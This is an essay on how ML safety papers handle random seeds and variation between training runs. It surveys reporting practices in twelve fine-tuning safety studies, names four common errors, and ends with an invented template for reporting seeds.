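The most systematic count of how papers use random seeds covers language processing in general rather than safety. For *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". He read 85 articles from 2015 to 2021 and classified each by which of five ways it used random seeds.

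| Use of the seed | Verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Train with several seeds and keep the best model | Safe | 12 |
| Combine the predictions of models trained with different seeds | Safe | 13 |
| Measure how sensitive a model is to the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Use one fixed seed throughout | Risky | 24 |
| Compare methods by varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

The risky uses add up to 48 articles, or 56%, and Bethard saw no improvement over the years.

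Researchers often fix one seed to make their results repeatable. Bethard objects that this doesn't guarantee repeatability, especially on GPUs, and that an arbitrary seed makes a method look worse than it could. The second objection applies to competitions for the highest score, but in a safety study an arbitrary seed can make a training recipe look more or less harmful than it usually is.

Bethard argues that comparing methods over several seeds, as other researchers had recommended, has different problems depending on the goal. If the goal is to find the best possible model from each method, most of the seeds produce models that nobody would choose. If the goal is to compare the methods in general, the seeds cover only a small part of the variation, because the hyperparameters stay the same. The goal can also change which method wins. The summarisation method that Hagmann and colleagues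 re-examined won at its best settings but lost when they included all the settings.

But many safety studies ask a narrower question, such as whether one fully specified recipe does more damage than another. Varying only the sources of randomness is the right approach for that question, as long as the conclusion is limited to those settings. If we accept such comparisons, the number of clearly faulty articles falls from 48 to 24 (28% of the sample), all of which used a single fixed seed. That percentage is probably too low for the whole field, because the search missed articles that used one seed without mentioning it.

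A developer can reasonably train ten models and release the safest, but that model's score doesn't measure how safe models trained the same way usually are. The released model also needs a new test, because the lowest of several noisy harmfulness scores is usually lower than that model's true score.

### Which sources researchers study

*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviews 415 papers that address randomness in training or prompting. Of these, 254 only acknowledge the problem, for example by averaging several runs, and 161 study it in more detail. The 161 include 35 papers on fine-tuning language models, of which 20 study the random seed as a whole, 13 the initialisation, 11 the order of the data, 6 the choice of data and 4 the hyperparameters. Some papers study more than one of these.

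The "random seed" is the most popular choice of what to study, but it is the least informative because it usually combines initialisation and training order. The surveyed papers have a special interest in randomness, so ordinary fine-tuning papers probably separate its sources even less often. The survey includes papers up to July 2024, and none of the 56 that measured the effects of randomness did so for methods such as LoRA, which train only a small number of weights.

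A survey by Pecher and colleagues found that researchers used anywhere from a few runs to thousands, almost always without explaining their choice. Many ignored interactions between sources of randomness, and papers on the same question often disagreed, for example about whether larger models vary less. The survey suggests that some of these disagreements arise because researchers attribute the effect of one source to another. This mistake is easy to make when two sources interact as strongly as initialisation and order can.

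The survey also calls data splitting the most important source of variation, although few papers study it. A new split also changes the test questions, as in the resampling by Bouthillier and colleagues, so the finding may not apply to a fixed safety test.

### Twelve safety papers

The table below describes twelve papers from 2025 and 2026 on safety after fine-tuning or other post-training. The papers are a convenience sample, so the counts don't show how common each practice is.

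In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on behaviour that is appropriate in one context, such as keeping research data. The models then showed the same behaviour where it is harmful, such as keeping the private data of an app's users. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied changes to a model's weights that are meant to stop other people from fine-tuning it for harmful purposes.

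A dash means the main description of the experiment doesn't give the information. For Lin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, the table covers only their tests of stage order.

| Paper | Runs per recipe | What the seed changed | Training data redrawn | Settings varied | Meaning of the error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 5 | Order, presumably initialisation | No | Dataset, epochs | Lowest to highest run |
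| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Apparently 1 | – | No | LoRA rank and layers | Standard deviation over settings |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 2 | – | No | Base model, training length | Test noise (p-values) |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 5, with 4 in the main result | Probably order and initialisation | No | Training method, rank, learning rate | Test noise, by question |
| Domingues and colleagues | 1 | Nothing (one seed) | No | Base model, dataset | Test noise, by item |
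| Lu and colleagues | 3 | Later training stages and evaluation | No | Position and amount of safety text | Standard deviation over runs of the later stages |
| Chang and colleagues | 2 per base model | Order | No | Pretraining data, safety data | Choice of corpora or prompts |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 | – | No | Stage order | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 | – | No | Stage order | None |
| Rao and colleagues | 1 | – | No | Stage order, answer length | No spread between runs |
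| Bakman and colleagues | 3 | – | In one control | Base model, added safety data | None (means only) |
| Rosati and colleagues | 3 | – | – | Learning rate, strength of the defence | ± without a definition |

In five of the twelve papers, each result seems to come from a single run. Only Chang and colleagues report varying the shuffle order on its own, and none of the twelve papers reports varying only the initialisation. The error bars have at least five different meanings. Some of the papers with unhelpful error bars, such as Schreiber and Goldstein's and Drake and Eberstadt's, still publish the result of every run, so readers can recalculate the uncertainty.

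Redrawing the training data is the least common practice. In a control experiment, Bakman and colleagues drew 391 random examples from Dolly ten times for each model. They also wrote new test questions for every draw and published only the average of the ten runs. Even if they had published the individual results, those would mix the effects of the training examples, the test questions and the training run.

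Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on misaligned answers from 12 datasets, one for each combination of three topics and four tasks. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic, such as medicine. The datasets differ in content, so comparing them doesn't measure how much results would change if one dataset were sampled again.

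### Four common reporting errors

The first error is to treat a result from a single fixed seed as free of training randomness. Domingues and colleagues made this error when they ruled out training randomness because each harmful run shared its seed with its control.

Giving each dataset its own seed, still shared by the harmful run and its control, would have reduced the influence of that one seed without training any more models. Each model's average over 13 datasets would then also be an average over 13 sets of random choices, so an initialisation effect with variance V(I) would contribute V(I)/13 to the variance of that average, instead of up to the full V(I).

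A second mistake is to assume that a test's sampling error also covers the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how much work this can waste. Researchers at the Greek company Sophea AI fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and compared single runs on a test of 1,000 questions, which has a sampling error of about ±3.4 points. When accuracy didn't improve, they spent several weeks treating this as a problem with the data and built five more training sets.

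They then trained one recipe with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so part of the drop may be due to formatting.

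The paper describes the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error, but doesn't specify which figures it compares. The ±3.4 appears to be a 95% margin, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large, and the variance is more than six times as large. With both sources combined, the margin for a single run is about ±9 points instead of ±3.4.

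Even that margin is uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The estimate is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The researchers calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. If we use the ends of the interval instead of 4.4, the number of seeds needed to detect the largest effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

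The only accuracy effect that survived was a 6.9-point difference between two training methods, found by comparing 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

The third error is a plus-or-minus figure with no stated source. Rosati and colleagues report results over three random seeds, but in their setup paragraph they don't define the ± or explain what the seeds change. One entry, 176 ± 288, is the number of training steps until a protected model either regains dangerous biological knowledge or breaks down.

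The ± in this table is almost certainly the standard deviation over runs. The step counts appear to be multiples of ten, and runs of 10, 10 and 510 steps have a mean of 176.7 and a standard deviation of 288.7, which matches the entry if the decimals are cut off. The standard error would have been 167.

The reconstruction also shows that the mean isn't close to any of the three runs. Two ended almost immediately, and the third continued for 510 steps, apparently the maximum. Listing the three numbers would have been clearer. The cause of the difference is unknown, because the defence modifies five randomly selected layers, and the seed may have changed which layers were modified as well as the order of the data.

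Changing the random seed can alter less of a training run than the experimenter intended. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, a study of models that process images and text, all three seeds of each recipe used the same shuffle order.

Calculated from the paper's scores for each seed, the main method's average over six benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.27 points, which suggests a standard error of 0.16 points for the mean of three runs. If shuffle order contributes as much variance as the sources that varied between runs, and doesn't interact with them, the true standard error is 0.31 points, about twice as large. According to the paper, the intervals should widen only modestly with proper shuffling, but the paper doesn't test this.

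A shared order does less harm when a paper compares two versions of the method that saw the same batches, because any shared effect of order cancels. It matters more when the paper uses its three seeds to show that a result doesn't depend on one lucky run, because all three runs could be lucky in the same way. An experimenter can catch this error before training by printing the IDs of the first few examples under each seed. If they match, the shuffle has not changed.

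### Scores that hide different answers

The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds doesn't measure how often runs disagree on individual answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false reading questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. On a task about word meanings, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and two runs disagreed on 21% of the items.

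The paper calls these standard deviations "variance", although its formula takes a square root. The largest value, 18.2, is therefore a standard deviation of 18.2 points of accuracy. If it were a variance, the standard deviation would be only 4.3 points.

Publishing several measures also helps readers find mistakes. For a task on recognising paraphrases, Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90.3% and say that two runs were both correct on only 52% of items. These figures cannot both be right if they describe the same answers. Two models that are each wrong on 9.7% of items can together be wrong on at most 19.4%, so both must be right on at least 80.6%. This example therefore cannot support the general point, though the other results still do.

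### When one run is enough

Repeating every experiment would waste compute. The image-and-text study reports training its 13-billion-parameter models only once because of the cost. Detecting the larger effect in the Greek study would have taken about 22 runs for a single comparison. A team with a limited budget may learn more from testing another model or dataset than from running the same recipe again.

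One run per recipe is enough if the effect is much larger than any plausible variation between runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two single runs has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, to be significant at the 5% level. A difference from the original model only has to exceed 1.96σ, because the original's weights are fixed. The thresholds below are in percentage points and ignore test noise.

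| Standard deviation between runs | Gap needed between two fine-tuned models | Gap needed from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 7.8 |

A single run cannot provide σ, so it has to be estimated from repeated runs of a similar recipe. The safest choice is the high end of the plausible range, which was nearly 4 points for the most variable recipe of Fraser and colleagues.

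Bakman and colleagues trained four models on texts about selecting farm animals by sex. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality then rose by at least 27.6 points in every model, which one run of each would have been enough to establish. On questions about physical safety, however, the rate rose by only 5.6 points in one Llama model and 6.3 in the other. The 5.6-point increase would be significant with one run only if σ were below 2.9 points, or below 4.9 with the average of three runs. Readers most need the spread between seeds for small increases like these, but the paper gives only the means.

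One run is also enough to check a single model before release, or to show that a result is possible. For example, if one model repeatedly gives instructions for a crime after training on harmless data, such training can have that effect, even if most other runs would turn out differently.

A single run is much weaker evidence that something does not happen than that it can. If one run in three goes badly wrong, a study with one run has a 67% chance of missing the problem. The chance is still 30% with three runs and falls to 4% with eight. Showing that a method is robust to training order, or that a model is immune to emergent misalignment, therefore takes more runs than finding a large effect. Counting the seeds that gave significant results does not replace those extra runs.

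### A reporting template

Papers could avoid most of the problems above by including a short table like the one below. The example describes an invented study that tests whether a protective method reduces the damage from fine-tuning on customer-support conversations. A study with a single run could use the same template and state that it did not measure the spread between runs.

| Item | Entry |
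|---|---|
| Claim | The method lowers harmfulness for this base model, data pool and set of hyperparameters |
| Runs | 8 with the method and 8 without, in pairs; no runs left out |
| Changed between pairs | Training subset (5,000 of 50,000 conversations), LoRA initialisation and shuffle order, all together |
| Same within each pair | Subset, initialisation and order; the first 100 training examples confirm this |
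| Hyperparameters | Learning rate of 0.0001, chosen for task accuracy from three values with one run each; the same for both recipes |
| Checkpoint | End of the third epoch, chosen before training |
| Safety test | 440 requests, three answers each at temperature 0.7; one judge for all runs |
| Harmfulness without the method (%) | 18, 21, 16, 23, 19, 25, 20, 18; mean 20.0, standard deviation 2.9 |
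| Harmfulness with the method (%) | 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 17; mean 16.0, standard deviation 1.3 |
| Difference | −4.0 points; 95% interval −6.3 to −1.7, from the eight paired differences |
| Included in the interval | Subset, initialisation, order, hardware and the randomness of the answers |
| Not included | Other base models, learning rates, judges and kinds of request |
| Published files | Seeds, training subsets, all answers and their labels |

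The method lowered harmfulness in all eight pairs, but the individual reductions ranged from 1 to 8 points. A team that trained only one pair could have reported either figure.
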